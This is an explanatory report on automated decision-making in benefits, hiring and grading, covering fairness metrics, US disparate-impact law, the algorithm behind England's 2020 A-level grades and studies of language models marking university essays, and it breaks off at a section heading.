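# Automated decisions in grading, benefits and hiring: where they failed and which safeguards were tried

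## Automated decisions and what fairness can mean

Schools, welfare agencies, insurers and employers use software to grade, score, rank and reject people. Some of these programs only sort files for a clerk, while others decide whether a student gets a university place or a family gets help with the rent, without an official looking at the case first. Whether such a system is fair depends on the definition of fairness, and lawyers, statisticians and the people affected tend to define it differently.

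Dana, an invented claimant, learns by letter that her housing benefit has stopped. The agency's program had compared her declared income with tax records, found a mismatch caused by a job she had left the year before, and cancelled the payment without anyone opening her file. This is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes, or in practice settles, without a person weighing the case. If the program had given Dana a risk score and passed her file to a caseworker, it would have been decision support, meaning software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Human review, which Dana may get if she appeals, means that a person checks a machine's result before it takes effect or after a complaint.

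The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that decision support in effect becomes automated decision-making when a caseworker accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the system is making the decisions and to supervise it accordingly.

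### Rules, statistical models and language models

Dana's program followed rules that a programmer wrote in advance, which stopped the payment if recorded income exceeded declared income by more than a certain amount. The EDPS counts such programs as automated decision-making even though they contain no AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, gave a hiring example in *Select Issues* (2023) of a chatbot that asks candidates about their qualifications and rejects those who lack a preset requirement. Anyone with the rules and the data can recalculate the result by hand, so mistakes are fairly easy to find, but a bad rule repeats the same mistake in every file it applies to.

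Developers build statistical models differently, by collecting past cases with known results, such as claims that investigators judged fraudulent or employees whom managers rated highly, and fitting a formula to them. The fitting procedure adjusts the weight of each item of data until the formula's scores match the known results as closely as possible, so nobody picks the criteria one by one. If past investigators looked hardest at one district, people from that district will get high scores. Deleting the column for ethnicity may not help, because a postcode can serve as a proxy (a permitted piece of data that stands in for a protected trait).

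A model can also give weight to irrelevant features. Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, gave much higher marks to the same video after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the test in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He guesses that the training data held no real signal of job skill but many superficial features that happened to correlate with good ratings.

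Language models are AI systems trained on text that can read an essay or a résumé and return a score or judgement. The operator can describe the task in ordinary words, such as asking for a mark out of 20 against a list of criteria, without fitting the model to the agency's past cases. Such a model could read Dana's letter about her old job, which the income rule could not use. But there is no rulebook or short list of weights to inspect, and changing the wording of the instructions can change the score. The model will give reasons on request, but those reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the score.

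Many systems combine several methods. An agency might use a language model to read the documents, a statistical model to score the claim, and a fixed rule to stop payment above some threshold. When something goes wrong, it matters a good deal which part caused the error.

### Fair procedure

One family of fairness standards concerns how the decision-maker treats the person, whatever the result. It has four parts, most of which are missing in Dana's case.

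An agency that uses software to help decide benefits claims owes each claimant notice that a decision is coming and that software has a part in it. It also owes her reasons specific enough to answer. If the agency tells her "our records show wages from this employer in March," she can reply that she left in February, but "your claim did not meet our criteria" doesn't tell her what to dispute. She should have a chance to answer, ideally before payments stop, since a family can lose its home while waiting for an appeal. An identifiable person or office should have the power to change the result and the duty to defend it.

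Reasons are of little use without a hearing, and a hearing is of little use if the official cannot overrule the computer or is afraid to. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. It also says the software should automatically refer unclear cases to a person, including those where income records conflict with declared income, as in Dana's case.

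Narayanan thinks that reformers have undervalued procedural standards. Explanation, appeal and the ability to contest a result protect individuals while a system is in use, whereas bias audits, which test whether a system treats groups differently, mostly belong to the design stage. He argues that missing procedure was the root cause of a cluster of scandals, particularly those in which agencies accused people of welfare fraud based on flawed data and gave them no way to appeal.

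Still, fair procedures can miss unequal treatment of groups. An agency could give every claimant a courteous letter and a proper hearing while its software sent investigators to one ethnic group twice as often as another. No single hearing would reveal the disparity, so someone has to compare the groups.

### Fair outcomes, with numbers

Suppose Dana's agency replaces its income rule with a statistical model that flags people for fraud investigation. The model covers two groups of 1,000 people each, and we assume we know who really broke the rules. All the figures are invented.

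| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Broke the rules | 100 | 200 |
| Did nothing wrong | 900 | 800 |
| Flagged, and had broken the rules | 45 | 80 |
| Flagged, but had done nothing wrong | 45 | 80 |
| All flagged | 90 | 160 |
| **Base rate** (rule-breakers ÷ group) | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| **Selection rate** (flagged ÷ group) | 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9% | 160 ÷ 1,000 = 16% |
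| **Impact ratio** (selection rate ÷ highest selection rate) | 9 ÷ 16 = 0.56 | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 |
| **False positive rate** (wrongly flagged ÷ those who did nothing wrong) | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| **False positive share** (wrongly flagged ÷ group) | 45 ÷ 1,000 = 4.5% | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
| **False discovery rate** (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 45 ÷ 90 = 50% | 80 ÷ 160 = 50% |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome really is in each group, so it describes the groups rather than the model. The other five measures describe what the model does, and they support different conclusions about whether it is fair. The agency can defend itself with the false discovery rate, because half of the flags are wrong in both groups and a flag therefore means the same thing whoever gets it. An honest person in group B can reply with the false positive rate, because she has a one in ten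 chance of a wrongful investigation, while an honest person in group A has a one in twenty chance. Both arguments are correct. When base rates differ, making one outcome measure equal across groups can make another unequal.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend, had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White ones. Narayanan points out that COMPAS did satisfy other statistical criteria, including calibration (roughly, that a given score means the same risk in each group), which may be incompatible with equal error rates.

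Some of these measures are much easier to compute than others. To compute the false positive rate, the agency must know how many people did nothing wrong, which it cannot learn without investigating people the model did not flag. The false positive share avoids this problem by dividing by the whole group, which the agency can count. Employers face a harder problem because they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. That is one reason hiring disputes focus on selection rates and impact ratios, which require only counts of how many people applied and how many got through.

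The meaning of an impact ratio also depends on whether selection helps or harms people. The group with the highest selection rate has an advantage in hiring but a disadvantage in a fraud check, where a ratio of 0.56 for group A means that its members are investigated a little over half as often as members of the most investigated group.

The model is right about 900 people in group A (45 caught, 855 correctly left alone) and 800 in group B (80 caught, 720 correctly left alone). That is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%, but a program that flagged nobody would also be right 85% of the time. Even at 99% accuracy, the model would misjudge 20 people. A system can be accurate on average and still be unfair to an individual, because the average describes the agency's whole caseload. If Dana is among the 125 people the model wrongly flagged, her complaint is that nobody considered the facts of her case,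 and average accuracy doesn't address that.

Equal results across groups would not settle the matter either. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether the state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed. He makes a similar point about hiring tools, some of which score candidates on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. He has called such products elaborate random number generators, and choosing candidates at random would do well on group comparisons because it tends to select every group at about the same rate. As far as he knows, vendors have submitted their tools to audits for bias but never to independent audits of whether they predict job performance.

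### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Discrimination law considers both intent and statistical outcomes. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A program that deducted points for being a woman would be a clear example. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that result.

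The US doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both shut out Black applicants and employees disproportionately. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A case now goes through three steps:

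1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Step three can matter for software because developers often produce several comparably good versions while building a model. The EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer who passed over a less discriminatory version might be liable.

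In their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for how big a gap must be to count at step one. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, regulators will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. In the EEOC's example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the White applicants (60%) and 12 of the Black applicants (30%) pass. The impact ratio is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5, well below 0.8.

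The EEOC (2024) prints the rule in its regulations together with a list of exceptions, and the exceptions matter as much as the rule:

- **Small numbers.** If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6. Had it hired one more woman, the ratio would be 0.8 and the alarm would go quiet.
- **Large numbers.** If a program passes 50% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is a comfortable 0.9. With 50,000 applicants in each group, that is 2,500 fewer people through the door, a gap that chance would not explain. Regulators may treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.
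- **Who applies.** An employer may have scared off applicants from one group, who then never enter the count. A special recruiting drive can distort the pool the other way.
- **The bottom line.** Regulators usually look at the whole hiring process first. If the final numbers pass, they do not normally expect the employer to check each stage, so a lopsided screening program can go unexamined when later interviews make up the difference.

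The four-fifths test can give opposite results for the same decisions, depending on which outcome is counted. In the invented fraud check of 2,000 people, 9% of group A and 16% of group B were flagged, a ratio of 0.56, which is far below the 0.8 threshold. But 91% of group A and 84% of group B were left alone, a ratio of 0.92, which is safely above it. In 2023 the EEOC called the test "merely a rule of thumb". The 1978 Guidelines do not apply to age or disability, which other statutes cover.

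The US government is now challenging the doctrine behind the rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office mainly argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer who fears liability for the numbers alone will start adjusting decisions by race. Its example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where White firefighters did better on a promotion exam and the department had to choose between risking a lawsuit over the results and throwing them out because of race. On the Office's reading,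 employers need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be job-related.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the other side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that hiring software can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that the right test is whether a screen measures what the job requires. The two sides differ over how much an employer must prove. The worry about race-conscious adjustment is legitimate, but a presumption in the employer's favour suits a typing test for typists much better than it suits a balloon game that nobody outside the vendor has checked.

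The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, final action was projected for November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines.

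The US Education Department decided in July 2026 to stop treating school policies that fall harder on one group of students as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Under that standard, the department would presumably have no grounds to act against a grading program that marked one group down by accident, however wide the gap in marks.

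## England's 2020 exam grades, set by a statistical model

On 13 August 2020, students across England received A-level grades that exam boards had calculated with a formula because no exams had been held. Four days later Ofqual, England's exam regulator, dropped those grades. Students sit A levels at about 18, mostly in three subjects, and universities make offers that depend on the results. Grades run from A* to E, with U (ungraded) for a fail. Grades for GCSEs, which students sit two years earlier, were due a week after the A-level grades under the same system.

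On 18 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that the summer's exams would not go ahead because of the coronavirus but that students would still get grades. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to standardise those grades across schools and to keep their distribution close to that of earlier years. Ofqual therefore had to meet this national target as well as estimate what each student would have got in an exam.

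The fullest account of what Ofqual did is its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published on A-level results day.

### Teacher grades and rank orders

Schools sent the exam boards the grade that teachers thought each student would most likely have got in each subject's exam. Ofqual called this a centre assessment grade, a "centre" being a school or college. Schools also ranked the students within each grade, and the boards combined these rankings into one list for the subject, from strongest to weakest. At least two teachers signed off the judgements, and the head of the school declared them correct. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades or rankings to students or parents, so that nobody would pressure the teachers. More than five million grades and rankings arrived in early June.

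The teachers' grades were too high, as Ofqual had expected. In ordinary years about half of teachers' estimates are right, a third are too high and a sixth are too low. In 2020 teachers put 13.9% of A-level entries at A*, against 7.7% in the 2019 exams, and 64.9% at B or better, against 51.1%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

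Some schools also graded more generously than others, since there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. Equally good students could therefore get different grades depending on their school. This was a good reason to standardise, and Ofqual gave it, rather than the national total, as its main one.

Teachers are better at ranking students than at grading them. If a teacher marks everyone in a class one grade too high, the ranking is still correct. In earlier research, the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but, for most classes, did not use their grades.

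### From a school's past to a student's grade

For each grade in each subject at each school, the exam boards calculated:

**P = c + r(q − p)**

All the symbols except r are percentages of students who get that grade *or better*.

- **c** is the school's own record in the subject. For A levels this meant the results of 2017, 2018 and 2019 added together.
- **p** is the result that those past students would have got if they had done as well as students nationally with similar GCSE scores.
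- **q** is the same prediction for the 2020 class.
- **r** is the share of students whose GCSE records the boards could find, either in the past classes or in the 2020 class, whichever share was lower.
- **P** is the share of the 2020 class that will get the grade or better.

The difference q − p measures how much stronger or weaker the new class looks than earlier classes. If a school's students usually do better than expected from their GCSEs, that advantage is already in c, and the school keeps it. If the boards could find no GCSE records, r is zero and the class gets the school's past results.

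To get p and q, Ofqual divided past students nationally into ten equal bands by average GCSE score and calculated what share of each band had reached each grade in the subject. In its example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.1% of the bottom band. The boards multiplied these rates by the number of the school's students in each band and added up the results.

Ofqual's worked example is a class of 35. The boards have GCSE records for 31 of them, including four in the top band. National rates predict 2.0 A*s for the 31, or 6.5%, compared with 5.2% for the school's past students, a difference of 1.3 points. The model multiplies that difference by r, the share of the class with GCSE records (31 ÷ 35, or 0.89), to get 1.2 points. Adding this to the school's past A* rate of 6.7% gives 7.9%.

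| Grade or better | c (past results) | p (predicted, past) | q (predicted, 2020) | P (result) | Students out of 35 | Rank of students who get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 19.7% | 18.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% | 8 | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 47.5% | 17 | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.1% | 28 | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 32 | 29–32 |
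| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 34 | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 | 35 |

(Ofqual's tables contain small inconsistencies. The school has 89 past students in one step and 91 in another, and its past share at A or better is 19.1% early on and 19.7% in the final sum. With either figure the same students get the same grades.)

The boards then matched the teachers' rank order to column P. Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the top three students get an A*. Since 96.9% of 35 is 33.9, 34 students get an E or better and the student in 35th place gets a U. Her teachers may have given her a C, but in a class this size the calculation does not use teachers' grades.

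As a further adjustment, the boards gave every student a notional mark, with each grade 100 marks wide and the students spread across it by rank. They then moved the grade boundaries nationally until each subject's total fitted its prediction. In the example, the 17th student holds a B only because 16.6 rounds up to 17. Her notional mark is about 401 and the boundary is 400, so a small rise in the boundary would drop her to a C. The 35th student has about 46 marks and needs 100 for an E. In a normal year, senior examiners look at students' scripts before they settle the boundaries, but in 2020 there were no scripts. Teachers had ranked the students, but nobody judged whether a given student deserved a given grade, so these were automated decisions.

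### Small classes

A school's record means little if three students a year take the subject, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured size with the harmonic mean of two numbers, the entrants in 2020 and the entrants in the school's past data:

**H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n₂₀₂₀ + 0.5/n_past)**

H is the harmonic mean of the class size and the number of past students, an average that stays close to the smaller number. For an invented class of 8 at a school with 24 past students, the plain average is 16 and H is 12. Students got their teachers' grades if H was below 5 and the formula's if it was above 15. In between, the boards mixed the two on a sliding scale, so at 12 the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula's for 70%. Students at schools with no history in a subject also got their teachers' grades.

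Ofqual knew that using teachers' grades for small classes would favour those classes, because teachers' grades tended to be high. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national totals on target, but decided against it. That change would have given students in large classes lower grades than their own school's prediction, to offset generous grades elsewhere. Rejecting it seems the right choice between the two, but it left small classes with an advantage.

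The advantage of small classes was large in some subjects. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades unaltered, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. The gap was 17.5 points in music and 15.8 in German. In maths, where only 9.1% of schools had such small classes, it was 0.4 points.

### How accurate the grades were

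Ofqual tested the model on 2019 by comparing its grades with students' real exam results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject.

That is a less impressive figure than it sounds. There are only seven grades, and a band of one grade either side covers three of them. For a student whose university wants a B, the difference between a B and a C is the whole question. The rate of exact matches, for schools of all sizes, was 67.9% in history, 60.6% in maths and 49.7% in French. In maths, about 33,000 of the 84,000 entrants would have received a grade other than the one they earned. (Some small subjects did far worse, such as Italian at 26.7%, but the live system relied on teachers' grades for the smallest classes.)

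Ofqual's test of the model was also easier than the real task. Nobody had collected teachers' rank orders in 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam results. In 2020 the order was the teachers' best guess. Ofqual states that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings, but a correlation of around 0.8 could still leave many students in the wrong place, and there is no way to measure how many.

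Ofqual's own annex only partly supports its description of its chosen model as the most accurate one it had tried. In trials on four A-level and four GCSE subjects, at least one rival model matched slightly more grades exactly in every subject, by margins of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Ofqual also weighed equal treatment of schools and ease of delivery, and gaps that small would not have changed the outcome for many people. It also defended the model by saying that examiners disagree with each other at broadly comparable rates, although examiners, unlike the model, base their grades on the student's paper.

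### Grading one student from a group's results

Suppose that every school-level forecast was right. There would still be something wrong with the 35th student's U.

The model forecast that 3.1% of her class of 35, or about one student, would fail. That was reasonable, since four of the school's last 89 students had failed. But a forecast of one fail on average is compatible with none, two or three. If each student had an independent 3.1% chance of failing, there would be roughly a one in three chance that everybody passed. The model could not produce that result. It treated the average as a quota, so the student ranked last failed, however good her work was.

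The same thing happens with the top grades. Take an invented class of 20 at a college where nobody has got an A* in the subject for three years. One student this year has GCSEs in the top national band, and the rest are like their predecessors. On the rates in Ofqual's example, she adds about 0.36 to the expected number of A*s, or 1.8% of the class. The college's past results add nothing, and 0.36 rounds down to zero, so she gets an A at best unless the national adjustment moves her over the boundary. At a college with a couple of A*s every year, the same student would probably have got one.

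Ofqual stressed, as a reassurance, that no student's own GCSE results dictated her grade, because the model used GCSEs only to describe groups. This also meant that her GCSE results, the best hard evidence about her, counted only as her share of the class total, and any benefit from them was spread across the class.

The model also understated how much schools' results change from year to year. When Ofqual compared schools' GCSE English results in 2018 and 2019, the real changes were larger than those the model predicted. A school that had improved every year since 2017 got the average of its results from those three years, apart from any improvement that showed up in its new students' GCSEs.

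Without exams, every grade was a prediction, including the teachers' grades, but teachers and the formula used different evidence. A teacher's grade could be too generous and still be based on the student's own work, such as her essays or mock exam. The formula could give her a U because someone at her school usually failed. The Labour peer and lawyer Lord Falconer argued that the formula broke the 2009 Act that set up Ofqual, because the Act requires grades to reliably indicate a student's own knowledge, skills and understanding.

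### Equal treatment and who gained

Ofqual wrote that its approach "ensures fairness through equity of treatment" and had been proven not to favour or harm any demographic or socio-economic group. It based this on a comparison of the 2020 grades with those of 2018 and 2019. Among students with similar GCSE results and other characteristics, the gaps between ethnic groups and between richer and poorer students had barely changed. Students from the most deprived third of neighbourhoods got about 0.05 of a grade less than similar students from the middle third in 2019, and 0.02 less in 2020. The only change Ofqual considered substantial was that boys lost a lead of about a tenth of a grade over similar girls, which it saw as the continuation of an earlier trend.

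These results count against the common belief that the formula widened the gap between rich and poor. But a method designed to reproduce each school's past results was unlikely to change the gaps much. The test could detect a new bias between groups, but it could not detect that a strong student's grade was held down by a weak school's record if enough other students gained to keep the averages the same.

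In Ofqual's *Annex Q*, a supplement to the interim report, the regulator compared the formula's grades with the teachers' grades for students from poorer and richer neighbourhoods:

| Share of entries | 2019 exams | 2020 teacher grades | 2020 formula grades | Cut from teacher grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A\*, poorest third** | 5.07% | 9.90% | 5.70% | 4.20 points |
| **A\*, richest third** | 8.10% | 14.31% | 8.45% | 5.86 points |
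| **C or better, poorest third** | 72.64% | 85.02% | 74.60% | 10.42 points |
| **C or better, richest third** | 80.29% | 89.30% | 80.96% | 8.34 points |

Compared with their teachers' grades, richer students lost more percentage points at A*, though both groups lost a little over 40% of their A*s. Poorer students lost more at C or better. Compared with 2019, however, the share of poorer students getting C or better rose by 2.0 points, against 0.7 for richer students. The formula therefore hurt poorer students around the C boundary if the teachers' grades are the fair starting point, but slightly helped them if the previous year's exams are. Ofqual cited research finding that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students by more, which would justify a bigger cut. Without exams, nobody could check whether that was true of the 2020 students.

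The results by type of school are harder to defend. At independent (fee-paying) schools, the share of entries graded A or better rose from 43.9% to 48.6%, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large numbers of students. Class size is probably the main reason. Every school faced the same rule, but it preserved teachers' generous grading in small classes and removed it in large ones, and small private schools tend to have few entrants in each subject. Some of the rise may be a rebound, because independent schools had dropped 1.9 points the year before. Ofqual attributed the differences to normal year-to-year variation.

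### Results day, appeals and withdrawal

An early warning came from Scotland, where the exam authority released grades from a similar exercise on 4 August. It had lowered about 125,000 estimates, a quarter of the total, and cut results by 15.2% in the most deprived areas and 6.9% in the most affluent. The next day Kate Green, Labour's shadow education secretary, warned Williamson in a letter that English students would be judged on their schools' past rather than individual merit, and that fast-improving schools would lose out. She also asked how students would manage an appeal. Her letter is among the emails that Schools Week published.

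The same emails include a draft letter from Ofqual to Robert Halfon of the parliamentary education committee, whose members had called for transparency. Ofqual had outlined the model on 21 July but would not publish the full method until A-level results day, because students might work out their results early or wrongly believe they had. That worry was reasonable, but the delay meant outsiders could not examine the finished model before it took effect. Ofqual consulted its own panel of statistical and assessment experts. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help too, but withdrew the offer when it saw the non-disclosure agreement its members would have had to sign. The Society said Ofqual would not discuss the terms and took 55 days to reply.

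On results day, 58.7% of the 718,276 A-level grades matched the teachers' grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower and 2.2% were higher. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Grading was still the most generous on record, and the national share of grades at A or better rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. Students nevertheless saw the results as a computer overruling their teachers.

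Students could do very little to challenge their grades. Schools could appeal if they thought someone had used the wrong data or made an error in allocating grades. Students could complain if they had evidence of bias or discrimination, but they were not allowed to know their teacher grades or ranks until results came out. Neither route covered the ordinary complaint that the data were correct and the grade was still wrong. For these cases, Ofqual offered an exam in October, with results by Christmas, too late for a university course that began in the autumn.

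On 12 August, the day before the results, Williamson announced a "triple lock" that would let students appeal on the basis of a valid mock exam result, but he did not define "valid". On 15 August Ofqual published eight conditions for such appeals, which differed from what he had said, and suspended them within hours. On 17 August it decided to give each student the teacher's grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. GCSE results, published on 20 August, followed the same rule from the start. Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August.

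The reversal came after universities had acted on the first set of grades. UCAS, the university admissions service, said on 19 August that 15,000 students had lost their first-choice place because of those grades. Many now met the conditions of their offers and reapplied, and the most selective universities ran short of places.

### What the return to teacher grades cost

In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Ofqual researchers Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) compared the teachers' grades with the exam results of 2018 and 2019. The teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, at both GCSE and A level. The researchers found no substantial new bias. Students' earlier results, such as GCSE scores, were still by far the best predictor of their grades, slightly more so than usual. At A level, all the other student and school characteristics they studied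 explained less than 1% of the variation in grades.

There were some smaller differences under the teachers' grades. Students in the most deprived areas gained slightly more than others, perhaps because they had more room to move up. Boys' lead over girls at A level shrank a little. Grades rose slightly more at independent schools than at other schools, while A-level grades rose somewhat less at sixth-form colleges. Small classes got marginally higher grades than large ones. Dropping the formula did not remove the advantage of the schools that had benefited most from it, because they also did slightly better than average under the teachers' grades.

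So neither method was clearly fairer between social groups. The reversal made grades somewhat less fair between schools. Ofqual had always said that some schools were more generous than others, and the formula was its only tool for correcting this. After the reversal, a student with a strict and careful teacher competed for university places against students with lenient ones, and she got no correction unless the formula had given her a higher grade. Generosity also differed between subjects. An earlier Ofqual analysis, which Stratton and colleagues cite, found that the order of subjects by difficulty changed more than it usually does between years.

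No one knows how many students lost out in this way. Stratton and colleagues could compare patterns across years, but they had no 2020 exam results to check individual grades against, and their models left much of the variation unexplained. The class of 2019 was also disadvantaged, because an employer comparing two applicants' A levels will probably not remember which one sat exams.

The reversal, which gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's grade, was probably the least bad option left by mid-August. Half a grade of inflation, spread fairly evenly, harms any one student less than a two-grade cut she can't contest. Ofqual could have limited the harm by having people review the cases where the formula and the teacher were far apart, such as the 25,000 grades that fell by two or more, before anyone lost a university place. The reversal didn't help students whose teachers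 had graded and ranked them too low, because both of their grades were probably too low. Unless they could show bias or an error, they had to sit the exam in the autumn to get a higher grade.

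## Language models as markers of student work

Unlike the formula that graded England's students in 2020, a language model can process the essays themselves, and lecturers have an obvious reason to want help with marking. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that marking a 1,500-word essay from each of 50 students, with 200 words of feedback each, means reading and writing 85,000 words, nearly the length of Orwell's *1984*. Companies that sell coursework systems to universities already advertise built-in AI grading.

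### From rubric to score

A language model marks an essay in response to a prompt, a text with instructions. The prompt usually includes the question the student answered, a rubric (a list of criteria describing the work that earns each score), the essay, and a request for a mark.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, sent each Estonian exam essay to the model nine times, once for each criterion in the national rubric, such as argument or punctuation. Each prompt for the younger students identified the writer as a ninth-grader, described what earned 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, and asked for reasons before a score. The nine scores gave a total out of 27.

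In zero-shot marking, a language model scores student work from a prompt that includes no marked examples. Developers can instead fine-tune the model, training it further on essays that people have already marked so that its scores move closer to the human marks.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest test is to count how often the model and a human give the same mark, but this overrates a model that sticks to middling marks, just as accuracy overrates a fraud check that flags nobody. If a lecturer rates two of ten essays low, six middling and two high, a program that rates every essay middling agrees with her on six.

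Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely two sets of marks agree and corrects for chance agreement. The calculation squares the gap between the two marks on each essay, measured in steps on the scale, and adds up the squares, so one two-step miss counts as much as four one-step misses. It then divides this sum by the average sum that would result from shuffling the program's marks among the essays at random. Kappa is 1 minus that ratio, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than shuffling.

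The program that marks every essay middling is one step off on four of them, so its first sum is 4. Shuffling identical marks changes nothing, so the second sum is also 4, and kappa is 1 − 4/4 = 0. A better program that correctly marks one of the low essays and one of the high ones, and marks the rest middling, has a first sum of 2 and a second sum of 6, so its kappa is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

Researchers also report rank correlation, which measures whether two markers put the essays in the same order. Two markers can have a perfect rank correlation even if one gives every essay ten marks fewer than the other, whereas that difference would lower kappa.

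### Three models at three universities

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan who volunteered their work. Every assignment already had its official mark out of 100. In March 2026 the researchers ran all of them through OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without marked examples. They wrote 27 versions of the prompt by combining three choices:

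- **Rubric:** none, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full criteria.
- **Past grades:** nothing, the share of earlier work that got each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Procedure:** mark straight away, consider each criterion in turn, or pick a degree class and then a mark within it.

They tried every version on a fifth of the assignments, chose the one with the smallest error for each model, and used it on the remaining 608.

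| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the final test | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best kappa, including combinations of models | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Best kappa, single model | 0.61 (GPT) | 0.41 (Claude) | 0.33 (Claude) |
| Best rank correlation, single model | 0.67 (GPT) | 0.46 (Claude) | 0.43 (Claude) |
| Same degree class as the human mark, best single model | 62% (Gemini) | 57% (Gemini) | 37% (Claude) |
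| Smallest average error, single model | 5.0 marks (GPT) | 5.1 marks (Gemini) | 8.3 marks (Claude) |

At Manchester Metropolitan, even the best model put nearly two thirds of the work in a different degree class from the official one. A first is 70 or above, an upper second 60–69, a lower second 50–59 and a third 40–49. GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so those two would have chosen the wrong model if they had relied on a trial at Cambridge.

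The prompt experiment offers little help to a lecturer writing her own instructions. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the version of the prompt, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5, and each model did best with a different version. Neither the full rubric nor the warning about bunching helped, and the rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. Versions that did well at one university often did badly at another, though some of that is probably chance because the trial set included only 27 Cambridge essays.

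### Marks pulled toward the middle

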